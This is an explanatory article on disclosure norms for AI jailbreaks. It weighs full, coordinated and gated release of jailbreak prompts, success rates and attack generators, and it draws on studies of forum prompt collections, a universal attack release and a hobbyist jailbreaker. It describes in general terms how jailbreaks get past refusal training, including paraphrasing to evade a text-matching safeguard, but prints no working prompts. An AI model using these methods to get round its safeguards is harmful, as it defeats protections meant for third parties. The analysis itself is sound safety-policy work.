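# Publishing Jailbreak Prompts and Automated Attack Generators: Risks, Benefits and Disclosure Norms

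## What is released, and whom it can help

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce output its developer's safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak wraps the forbidden request in other text that gets the model to answer. Since 2023, researchers, companies and hobbyists have published collections of jailbreaks, along with programs that generate new ones. This material helps developers fix their models and other people misuse them, so anyone who finds a jailbreak has to decide how much of it to release, to whom and when.

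Refusal training is only one safeguard. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also runs classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), controls who gets access, and monitors use afterwards, so a harmful request has to get past several systems. Two results in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggest that such layers vary a good deal in how well they hold. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (attacking a system to find and report its weaknesses) against one of its defences had not produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS argues that developers can make jailbreaks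 rare but cannot rule them out, because a model learns when to refuse from examples, and no set of examples covers every case.

### The things a finder can release

Someone who has found a jailbreak usually holds several things at once, and they differ greatly in their use to a stranger.

The least a publication can disclose is that a given model, on a given date, gave answers it should have refused. Users and regulators can act on that, while an attacker learns only that looking for a jailbreak would be worthwhile. A general description also tells readers what kind of approach worked. Publishing the prompt itself is a large further step. On CNAS's proposed scale for how far a jailbreak has spread, an openly available technique ranks below an openly available prompt.

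A published jailbreak can be a template or a finished prompt. A jailbreak template is reusable, and readers insert their own forbidden request. A finished prompt already contains the request, so it takes less effort to use but yields only one answer. A universal template is more dangerous than a finished prompt because the same text works for any forbidden request. A jailbreak collection is a shared set of templates or finished prompts.

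If a published model answer contains working instructions, its reader needs neither the jailbreak nor a model. This risk is easy to overlook because the answer looks like mere evidence that the jailbreak worked. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, propose keeping harmful answers and full prompts confidential, while leaving researchers free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. Some answers are illegal even to pass on in a report, a danger child-safety experts raised when Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted them about a common form for reporting AI flaws (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

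An attack generator is a program that automatically produces and tests new jailbreaks. Its code can remain useful longer than any single prompt, because after a developer has blocked the first hundred results, someone can run the program again to look for more. Defenders can also run it on each new version of a model before release.

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, according to a stated judge, who may be a human rater or another model. Success rates are mostly ordinary scientific results, but when they are published beside a list of prompts, they also rank the prompts, which spares a novice the trial and error of finding out which one to use. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the outputs that an AI researcher can choose to publish, from basic insights and detailed results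 through code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. Success rates would presumably count as detailed results, near the harmless end of that list, but this seems to understate the risk for jailbreaks, at least where the prompts themselves are public.

### From full release to none

Any of these items can go to everyone at once, to everyone later, to approved applicants, to the affected developers alone, or to nobody.

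Full disclosure means publishing all details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. The term and the case for it both come from computer security. According to *Disclosure Choices*, a guide from CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, supporters believe it lets users see how exposed they are, defend themselves and demand action from the vendor. Other researchers can also reproduce the finding, which a vaguer report may not allow.

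Delayed release usually means coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed embargo period. Under the procedure in CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the finder suggests a timeline, the two sides negotiate it, and they publish together. They typically leave out the proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker could copy. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues recommend that language model researchers contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication.

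Gated access means giving material only to people who apply and are approved. A team at the University of Washington did something close to this with Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could learn to guard against it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team published the code, sent the larger model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) to researchers who asked by email, and released the weights to everyone several months later.

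A private report tells only the developer about a flaw. If the finder stays silent, even the developer doesn't learn of it. CERT/CC points out that data on the results of silence are scarce because the flaws stay hidden from the public. There is therefore little evidence for claims that withholding works or that it fails.

A finder can also release different levels of detail at different times, publishing the bare finding on the first day and a general description after the fix, but never the model's answers. CERT/CC calls holding back some of the detail "limited disclosure". Researchers on language models may not often weigh these options. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024. None explicitly stated that the researchers had followed coordinated disclosure, and about half did not discuss ethics. The papers come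 from a neighbouring field that covers adversarial inputs, hidden backdoors and the reconstruction of private data. Many attacked older models, and some researchers may have told a developer without reporting it. Even with these limits, the result is striking because security researchers treat coordinated disclosure as routine.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. People on both sides borrowed much of their language from software security, and critics of the delay also took most of their arguments from it. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that those arguments depend on facts about software, and they listed factors to check case by case. They ask only whether a publication, on balance, promotes deliberate misuse or reduces it. They don't weigh scientific progress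 or public accountability, so finding that a publication promotes misuse is not enough by itself to justify withholding it.

How much a publication helps attackers depends first on what they would have known without it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". An attacker might discover the jailbreak independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in another group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to disregard the last possibility, because a hundred authors could each truthfully say that someone else would soon have published, and this reasoning would justify all hundred papers. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

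The second factor is how well attackers can use a publication. That depends on whether it reaches them, whether they can follow it, and how much of what they need it contains. Defensive work can also help attackers. For example, the design of a detection system can show them how to avoid detection. Finished jailbreak prompts are an extreme case because anyone who can copy text can use them.

Shevlane and Dafoe derive from these two factors a "Goldilocks zone" of skill, where publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. The zone depends on what is released. An insight mainly helps people just short of the researchers' own level, while code helps less skilled people, since more skilled people could rebuild it from the paper. A ready-made exploit extends the zone to people with hardly any expertise. On this reasoning, a finder who describes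 the approach but withholds the prompt excludes novices but not competent people.

The same two tests apply to defenders. Would the developer have known already, and can it use the information? A publication may offer a defensive idea or only warn of a problem, and a warning is worth little if developers already know about the problem. Every developer knows that language models can be jailbroken, but may well not know that a particular template gets through a particular classifier.

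Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that apply only to defenders. The first is how many more people or organisations will work on a solution after the release. The second is whether an effective solution exists, which depends on whether the weakness is fundamental to the system, whether the attack can be detected, and whether it would overwhelm any defence. The third is how hard the solution is to spread. A company can change its own website in one place, but replacing the locks in every building requires thousands of people to act.

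They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. In one of their examples, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive someone over the telephone, and nobody can issue a patch for the habit of trusting a familiar voice. This argument applies only partly to jailbreaks, because the weakness is in a developer's product. If the product is a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. A fix for a hosted model is therefore about as easy to spread as a fix for a website, but a complete fix is much less likely to exist.

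### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what attackers could do without it. The term became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined the marginal risk of open models as the increase in risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that in most cases the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk.

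A published jailbreak should be compared both with other jailbreaks and with other sources of the same answer, and people often misunderstand each other because they make only one of these comparisons. If ten working templates are already in circulation, an eleventh adds little. A jailbreak that extracts a page of an ordinary textbook also adds little, even if no other jailbreak exists.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks scores these separately. It measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort turns it into a running attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak with no gain over existing tools gets the lowest grade whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical model that, once jailbroken, identifies Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software.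 This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero today. The fourth score is zero for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and nobody else is likely to find. A public technique gets the maximum, so publication alone can raise a jailbreak's severity.

Baselines also change after the decision to publish. For models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow. Likewise, a jailbreak template that extracts nothing of value from this year's model may extract a good deal from next year's, if it still works. Predicting this is hard. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly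 for systems whose abilities depend on prompting and connected tools.

Judging a release by its marginal risk conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice. Marginal risk counts only the harm a release adds to what colleagues have already published. Shevlane and Dafoe would not let a finder discount earlier publications this way, because a field in which everyone does so ends up publishing everything. Marginal risk is the better estimate of what one more prompt will do this month, while Shevlane and Dafoe's approach is the better basis for a conference or company that is writing a rule.

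### Why the software model fits badly

For ordinary software, the case for publishing a flaw after a short delay is strong, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept it. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

The first difficulty with jailbreaks is fixing them. Lent and colleagues observe that a weakness may be endemic to a model, or that removing it may require prohibitively expensive retraining. A developer can teach a classifier to recognise the reported prompt, but a variant may still get through, and a classifier strict enough to stop the variants will also stop harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of this overblocking. For its model Claude Fable 5, it widened what it calls the safety margin, the harmless or low-risk requests that it blocks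 out of caution.

Google and its critics disagree about how partial the fixes are. Google has argued that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines, and has given this as a reason against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two claims are compatible if Google means fixing the underlying weakness, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean blocking the reported jailbreak and similar ones. The second kind of fix matters more for the timing of a release, since an embargo can reasonably end when the prompt stops working. Unlike a software patch, however, such a fix does not assure the finder that attackers can no longer use anything in the publication against an updated system.

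A single jailbreak can also affect several developers. A jailbreak transfers if it also works on models other than the one it was found on, whereas its universality depends on the range of requests it works for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares this to software flaws, which may also need several parties to fix, and recommends centres that would route each report to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that recipients do not share reports by default, so the finder has to notify each developer separately, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models and the finder reports it to only one, publishing it after that company's fix is full disclosure for the other three.

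Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot fix their copies. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer can stop further distribution, with help from the sites that host the files, but cannot revoke downloaded copies and by default does not see how people use them. Lent and colleagues call disclosure for such models an open problem and recommend making a best effort to warn the provider or the hosting platform. However, Kapoor and colleagues also point out that users can train away an open-weight model's safeguards. People who can do this gain little from a jailbreak prompt, so it mainly helps those who can run a model but cannot retrain it.

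Someone who discloses a jailbreak can also withhold less than someone who discloses a software vulnerability. A software advisory can list what users should update and omit the exploit, but a finished jailbreak prompt is the exploit, so a finder who wants outsiders to reproduce the exact result has to release it.

### A worked example of timing

The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect of timing. Someone with a finished jailbreak prompt reports it privately to the developer on day 0, and the developer needs 30 days to fix the problem. Publishing the prompt would lead 1,000 people who would otherwise never have had it to try it once each, at ten a day for 100 days. The prompt always works before the fix and never after it. For the open-weight model, all 1,000 people use copies that the fix cannot reach.

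| Date of publication | Extra successful attempts, hosted model | Extra successful attempts, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Day 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

With the hosted model, publishing on day 0 leads to 300 successes, ten a day for 30 days, and the remaining 700 people arrive too late. Publishing on day 30 adds no successes and lets other researchers study the prompt, so any defensive benefit is enough to favour publishing on that day. With the open-weight model, the same delay moves the 1,000 successes back by a month. Only permanent withholding changes the total, so the defensive benefit of publishing, perhaps a better next version, has to outweigh all 1,000 successes.

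The result for the hosted model depends heavily on the fix being perfect. If one attempt in ten still succeeds afterwards, publishing on day 0 leads to 370 successes and publishing on day 30 leads to 100 rather than none. The result also changes if the prompt works on other models. Suppose half of the 1,000 people try it on a second company's hosted model, whose developer learns of it only from the publication and also takes 30 days to fix it. Publishing on day 30 then leads to 150 successes on that model, even if the first company's fix is perfect.

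Assuming a steady ten a day probably understates the harm of early publication. If everyone rushes to try the prompt in the first month, publishing on day 0 leads to 1,000 successes on the hosted model too. Attackers can be fast, at least in software. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that more than half of the widely exploited flaws came under attack within a day of disclosure.

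For the open-weight model, the harshest assumption is that no fix reaches anyone, but some people use such models through hosting companies, which know what they are running and could add a filter. If 300 of the 1,000 use a hosting company and the filter is ready on day 30, publication on day 0 leads to 790 successes and publication on day 30 leads to 700, so the delay prevents only 90.

The example so far assumes that the developer acts promptly on a private report, which advocates of full disclosure doubt. Suppose instead that the developer does nothing until the prompt is public, and that two people a day find it without publication. Publishing at once leads to 12 successes a day for the 30 days a fix takes, or 360 in total. Staying silent leads to two a day for as long as the flaw stays open, which exceeds 360 after 180 days. If a 30-day embargo gets the developer to finish the fix in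 that time, the total is only 60. If the developer does nothing during the embargo and the finder then publishes, the total is 420. On these figures, a 30-day embargo prevents 300 successes if the developer acts and adds 60 if it doesn't, while the outcome of an open-ended embargo depends on the developer's diligence.

All of these totals count answers obtained, which may not lead to harm. A thousand answers available through any search engine matter less than one that a capable attacker could not have found elsewhere.

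## Prompt collections shared by enthusiasts

Hobbyists have shared jailbreaks on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service organised into separate servers, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Posting a working prompt there is a form of full disclosure. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this material. It appeared in August 2023, but the figures below come from a later revision, which covers December 2022 to December 2023, the first year of hobbyist publishing. They don't indicate how well such prompts work today, because newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

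### The first year of forum prompts

The researchers gathered prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They relied mainly on the labels users gave their own posts, and checked the extracted text by hand. They identified 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks. Three people then independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. Because the labels are based on what people called a jailbreak, some of these prompts may never have worked.

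Most jailbreak contributors were casual. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account produced 36 in 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models.

The study's "131 jailbreak communities" are groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues measured how many edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were close enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters lasted 42 days and involved two accounts and two sources, while the large ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts and seven sources.

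Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work, and the others disappear. Their tests support this only weakly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters succeeded 69% of the time and prompts from the smaller ones 64%. This gap is small compared with the difference in how widely the prompts spread.

Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One cluster, however, took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found users asking each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. These users evidently expected publicity to get their prompts blocked, the same effect that advocates of full disclosure expect and welcome.

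### How well the prompts worked

To measure success, Shen and colleagues took 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited at the time and had GPT-4 write 30 questions about each. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters and put every question to the models five times with every prompt, for a total of 107,250 samples. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question and failed if it refused or only described the topic in general terms. The answer did not have to be correct, so a successful attempt did not necessarily provide useful help with a crime.

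GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The jailbreak prompts raised the average to 69%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. The starting rate was high because OpenAI's policy was broad, also covering political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice. The model answered 97% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak and slightly fewer with one. For illegal activity, where refusal training had worked, the average prompt raised the rate from 5% to 52%, and the best prompt raised it to 100%. The overall average therefore understates the prompts' effect on the more dangerous requests.

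People had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones also succeeded more than 90% of the time on four models from other developers. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. This does not show that OpenAI failed to fix a public jailbreak for eight months, because the researchers ran their main tests on snapshots of the models from March 2023.

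### OpenAI's repair and its limits

A separate test by Shen and colleagues gives better evidence of repair. They tested three successive versions of GPT-3.5 with the 55 prompts from the large clusters and 129 drawn at random from the smaller ones.

| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Smaller clusters, average | Smaller clusters, best prompt |
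|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but by November most had stopped working. The model still answered questions asked without a jailbreak prompt as often as before, so OpenAI had not simply made it stricter about the topics. The researchers then used the failed prompts to ask harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, and the model still refused. They inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text regardless of the request inside it.

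This would explain why paraphrased prompts still worked. When Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts automatically, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to between 52% and 86%, depending on the method. A reworded prompt usually scored higher than the original within ten attempts. Blocking prompts by their meaning instead would have been difficult, because most jailbreaks in the collection closely resembled ordinary requests for role-play.

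How much publicity contributed to the repair is unclear. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other developers and one of the prompt-sharing websites. When they submitted the paper, only one developer, LMSYS, had acknowledged the report, though the website's security team was investigating. OpenAI may have acted on the report, the forums or its own monitoring, and the dates are consistent with all three. Comparing the smaller and larger clusters gives a rough check. If OpenAI had mainly blocked the most visible prompts, obscure ones should have survived much better. The average for the small clusters fell from 61% to 16%, against a fall from 67% to 10% for the large ones, so visibility made some difference but not a great one. However, every prompt in the sample had circulated somewhere, so the study cannot show what would have happened to a prompt kept secret.

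### Whether attackers already had it

Shen and colleagues released their code and all 1,405 jailbreaks, and planned to update the collection twice a year. They anonymised the people who posted the prompts but left the prompts usable. In their ethics statement, they accept that showing how a model can produce harmful content raises worries about misuse, but they consider raising awareness "even more crucial" because it helps developers and researchers build stronger safeguards. They also note that they used only publicly available data.

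Shared prompt collections help defenders. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), open-source developers soon began gathering jailbreaks from Twitter, Reddit and Discord into test sets for checking models. A fixed collection lets both developers and outsiders run the same prompts on each new version of a model. Shen and colleagues needed such a collection to show that OpenAI's safeguards changed between June and November.

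The usual defence of such a release, that attackers already have the material, is weaker for the Discord prompts, which made up a third of the collection (469 of 1,405). Users can join a Discord server only through an invitation link. The researchers found their six servers through a public directory, so a determined attacker could have found them too, but someone who only reads papers or browses datasets would not have seen these prompts without the release. Some of the people sharing the prompts had asked that they not circulate more widely. The release alerted developers to jailbreaks they might have missed, but it also made those jailbreaks available to everyone else.

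A rough estimate based on results from Shen and colleagues suggests that a ranked list of the openly posted prompts would have saved an attacker very little effort against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, although they remark that finding the effective prompts among so many can be slow and laborious. On that model, 50 of the 129 prompts from smaller clusters succeeded more than 80% of the time, so someone picking among them at random would have needed two or three tries on average to find one that good. In the large clusters, 37 of 55 prompts passed the same mark, so it would have taken one or two tries.

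After the November repair, only three prompts from the smaller clusters still exceeded 80%, and none from the large ones did. Assuming the three came from the same 129, someone trying those prompts in random order would have needed about 33 tries on average to reach one of them. At two minutes each, that would take a little over an hour, long enough to deter most curious teenagers but not a committed criminal. On a hosted model, though, each suspicious request also gives the developer a chance to notice the account, and a list of the prompts that still worked would let an attacker avoid nearly all of those requests. So the more prompts a developer blocks, the more it helps an attacker to know which ones still work.

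Enthusiasts, like academics, ranked jailbreak prompts. Users of one of the three websites voted on how well each jailbreak worked, and commenters on many forum posts argued about effectiveness. But nobody updated that website after May 2023, and by November the spring votes would have been a poor guide to what worked. This suggests that current results for individual prompts are the most sensitive part of a collection. An archive of old prompts that doesn't show which still work gives little help to people attacking a well-maintained hosted model, but it keeps most of its value as a test set.

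Old archives remain dangerous for other models. A model whose developer never trained its safeguards on the 2023 prompts may still be vulnerable to them, and old copies of open-weight models lack any newer safeguards. How much the prompts add depends on the model. Of two open-weight models in the study, Dolly answered 86% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, so the prompts added almost nothing, while Vicuna answered 48% without a jailbreak and 95% with the best one.

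People with little skill gain the most from a tidy collection. Shevlane and Dafoe's test of counterfactual possession depends on what an attacker would have known anyway, which differs between the 28 persistent accounts and a first-time visitor. The persistent users wrote many of the prompts and tested them as they went. The visitor would have had to read through thousands of posts, most of them about something else, since the three Reddit forums alone held more than 168,000. The description "already public" therefore fits the experts' position much better than the novice's. Shen and colleagues come close to conceding this when they explain that they chose forum prompts over automatically generated ones because forum prompts reach a broader audience and need no further work before use.

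### A jailbreak that outlived its publication

Advocates of full disclosure also argue that publication forces companies to repair their products. *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that counts against this. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested a jailbreak method that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and many of the leading models they tried were still vulnerable to it. They then developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly every model they tested.

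The short paper by Fire and colleagues does not list the models they tested or give any success rates, so "many" could mean half of them or nearly all. Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’*, wrote that the researchers had shown ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to be open to manipulation, but the paper does not identify any of the three as a model that failed the test. Leaving out the names avoids showing readers where to try the Reddit method, but it also means they cannot tell from the paper whether some developers had fixed the problem.

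Even so, the result suggests that posting a jailbreak is not enough to get it fixed. One likely reason is that nobody at the company has to read a forum post, and the post sets no deadline for a fix. Another is that users put less pressure on the company than they would over a flaw in ordinary software. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a web browser, the browser's users are the potential victims, and they can complain or switch to another browser. The victims of a jailbreak are mostly other people, such as the target of a fraud, while the person using the jailbreak would rather keep it. Pressure for a fix therefore has to come from journalists, governments or business customers, who may never see an obscure Reddit post.

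Private reporting did not work well in this case either. Fire and colleagues contacted several leading developers through official channels, including bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Several companies never replied. Others said jailbreaks were outside the scope of their programmes and pointed the researchers to other channels. Fire and colleagues do not say whether any company later fixed the jailbreak. Their experience gives hobbyists a reason to distrust private reporting, but no reason to think that posting works better.

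When Shen and colleagues collected their data in 2023, one Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members. By May 2025 it had about 141,000, according to Fire and colleagues, so a prompt posted there could reach ten times as many people. Many members were surely only curious, but with a larger audience, a prompt can do more harm each month it goes unfixed.

### Pliny the Liberator

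The best-known hobbyist publisher of jailbreaks is an anonymous figure who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. He posts them on X, usually soon after a developer releases a new model. He also publishes the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), he runs a Discord community with more than 20,000 members who develop jailbreaks together.

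In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and opened a $500,000 challenge for researchers to find new risks in them. Pliny announced a jailbreak on X almost at once and listed the kinds of forbidden answers he had obtained. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) contrasted this with a private submission to OpenAI. Publishing rather than reporting privately mattered less than it would have for a hosted model, since a private report could not have led to a fix for the copies people had already downloaded. A private report could still have helped OpenAI with the next version and drawn less attention to the weakness in those copies.

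Timing mattered more with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Less than 48 hours after Anthropic released the model, Pliny wrote on X that he had got past its safeguards and described in general terms the techniques he had combined. Because Anthropic hosts the model, even a few days' notice might have let the company respond before anyone copied him. Infobae reported the jailbreak as Pliny's claim and cited no independent test.

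Infobae, drawing on a profile in *Time*, reports that Pliny began to publish his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. He says that he does not want to cause harm, and that people need to understand the risks before malicious users exploit them. He has also worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the investor Marc Andreessen has given him money.

### The case for open posting

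The complaint about ignored warnings is the strongest part of this case, because the experience of Fire and colleagues makes it believable. When a developer does not answer private reports, the finder must either stay silent or publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that the reporting system works poorly, and add that companies' bounty programmes bind participants to indefinite confidentiality agreements. They write that many jailbreakers prefer to post on X. They expect that some do so for attention or in retaliation, and others to force a quick fix.

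They still consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly, because malicious users could collect dangerous information before the developer responds. A fast repair only partly addresses this objection, since anyone who saved a useful answer before the fix keeps it. A finder who publishes to force a repair within a week accepts a week of such collecting, and the harm depends almost entirely on what the model can help users do. Such publication was easier to justify with the chatbots of 2023 than with a model that can help someone break into a network.

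Open posting also lets the public check what companies claim. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said that the models resisted jailbreaks about as well as its o4-mini model on standard tests. Readers who also saw Pliny's post got a less favorable picture. But such posts can make models look easier to break than they are. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute observes that breaking models looks very easy on Twitter, while company papers can make it look very hard. He thinks some safeguards have improved a great deal, although all remain vulnerable, and he roughly measures their strength by how long his team needs for an attack. A screenshot of a successful jailbreak doesn't show whether it took ten minutes or two weeks, and people rarely post their failures.

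Another argument comes from open-source software, where publishing a problem brings in more people to solve it. Shevlane and Dafoe count this among the factors that can favour publication. It applies rather poorly to hosted models such as Claude, because outsiders cannot retrain them or adjust their classifiers. Only the developer's staff can block the many new jailbreaks that a community of 20,000 can produce. Outsiders can do more for open-weight models, because anyone can build and share a filter for them. Pliny's work with OpenAI also shows that a developer can use a jailbreaker's skill without anyone publishing a prompt.

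The claim that attackers already have a jailbreak is weakest just after a model launches. A prompt that has circulated for eight months has had time to reach most people who want it, but a jailbreak for a model released yesterday may be known only to its finder, so publishing it helps attackers much more. The finder cannot know who else is already using it, however, because some users, like those Shen and colleagues describe, want to keep their prompts off public platforms. That uncertainty is a good reason to warn the developer at once, but a much weaker reason to publish the prompt.

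Some of these benefits do not require releasing the prompt. In the post *from safety research prompt to cross model universal*, one independent researcher reported how vulnerable each tested model was to a universal jailbreak template but refused to publish the template. The researcher had begun contacting the affected developers in September 2025, wherever a reporting channel existed, and offered to share the template with others who got in touch. Readers of the post learn that the problem is widespread and which models have it, and developers have a public reason to respond. Without the template, however, readers cannot check the result themselves.

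Pliny moved in this direction on 24 July 2026. In a post that alluded to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 the month before, he claimed to have a universal jailbreak and said that he was withholding it for a disclosure period. This answers much of the objection to his earlier practice. It can also create pressure that his ignored warnings did not, because a company that knows when a prompt will become public has a reason to act before then. However, outsiders cannot test a prompt they do not have, so they have only his word that it works. The developer could confirm the result, but it has an interest in playing it down. An independent tester with confidential access could determine whether the prompt works without releasing it.

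## Attack generators released as code

A jailbreak collection becomes less useful as developers block its prompts, but someone with an attack generator can produce replacements. The best-known release of a generator came on 27 July 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which Zou, Wang and colleagues described a program that automatically searches for text that defeats a model's refusals. The six researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a research organisation in San Francisco) and Google DeepMind.

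The researchers ran the program on open-weight models and then tried the texts it generated on hosted ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides by Wang, Zou and colleagues about the work, gives success rates of 87% on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, 48% on the first Claude, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Without the attack, no model answered more than 8% of the requests. The scoring was favorable to the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any one of several generated texts got an answer.

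### The release of July 2023

Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". The paper came out on a Thursday, so the companies had a few days' notice at most, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* also lists Meta among the companies that received the results in advance. Notice could do little for Meta, because people had already downloaded its Llama 2 model.

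The researchers published the paper, the code, some example prompts and a test set of 500 harmful texts and requests. They said they were disclosing the research "in full", but they withheld some material. According to Metz, the paper included some of the generated strings and omitted others to prevent widespread misuse. Zou and colleagues also cut detailed dangerous instructions from the model answers they printed, and chose answers for the project's website that were vague enough to do little harm. Cutting the answers was sensible, but omitting some of the strings achieved much less, because anyone with the code could generate more.

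The researchers argued that releasing the attack gave attackers little, because the techniques were easy to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would have found them. Hand-written jailbreaks were also circulating widely, so they judged the added harm small "for the time being". They also wanted to raise awareness before companies built software agents that act on a model's output. In their slides, Wang and colleagues wrote that such agents would be far more worrying than a chatbot saying mean things, which did little harm at that point.

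The claim that any dedicated team would have found the attack is weaker than it looks. The same paper reports that most earlier automated attacks had failed against models trained to refuse, and that this one substantially advanced the state of the art. Zou and colleagues suspect that others had missed it because researchers were still concentrating on simpler problems, such as fooling text classifiers. That is plausible, and a well-funded team might have found it within months. But most people who can download and run a program don't belong to such a team. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, counterfactual possession was high for experts but low for ordinary programmers, who were helped mainly by the code.

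The judgement that the harm was small also held only for a time, as the researchers acknowledged by predicting that the risks would grow. Nobody can withdraw published code once they do. Code that was reasonable to release in 2023, when the targets were chatbots, remains available to people attacking agents in 2026, though it may no longer work well on them.

The companies responded politely but gave few details. Anthropic told Metz that it was researching ways to block such attacks and that more work remained. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said it would keep improving its chatbot's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety reported that the companies had taken "preliminary measures" but didn't describe them. The center had a stake in the story because it had supplied one of the researchers and some of the computing power.

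Zou and colleagues expected the exact strings they had shown to stop working, but not the method. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" and that anyone could create as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time.

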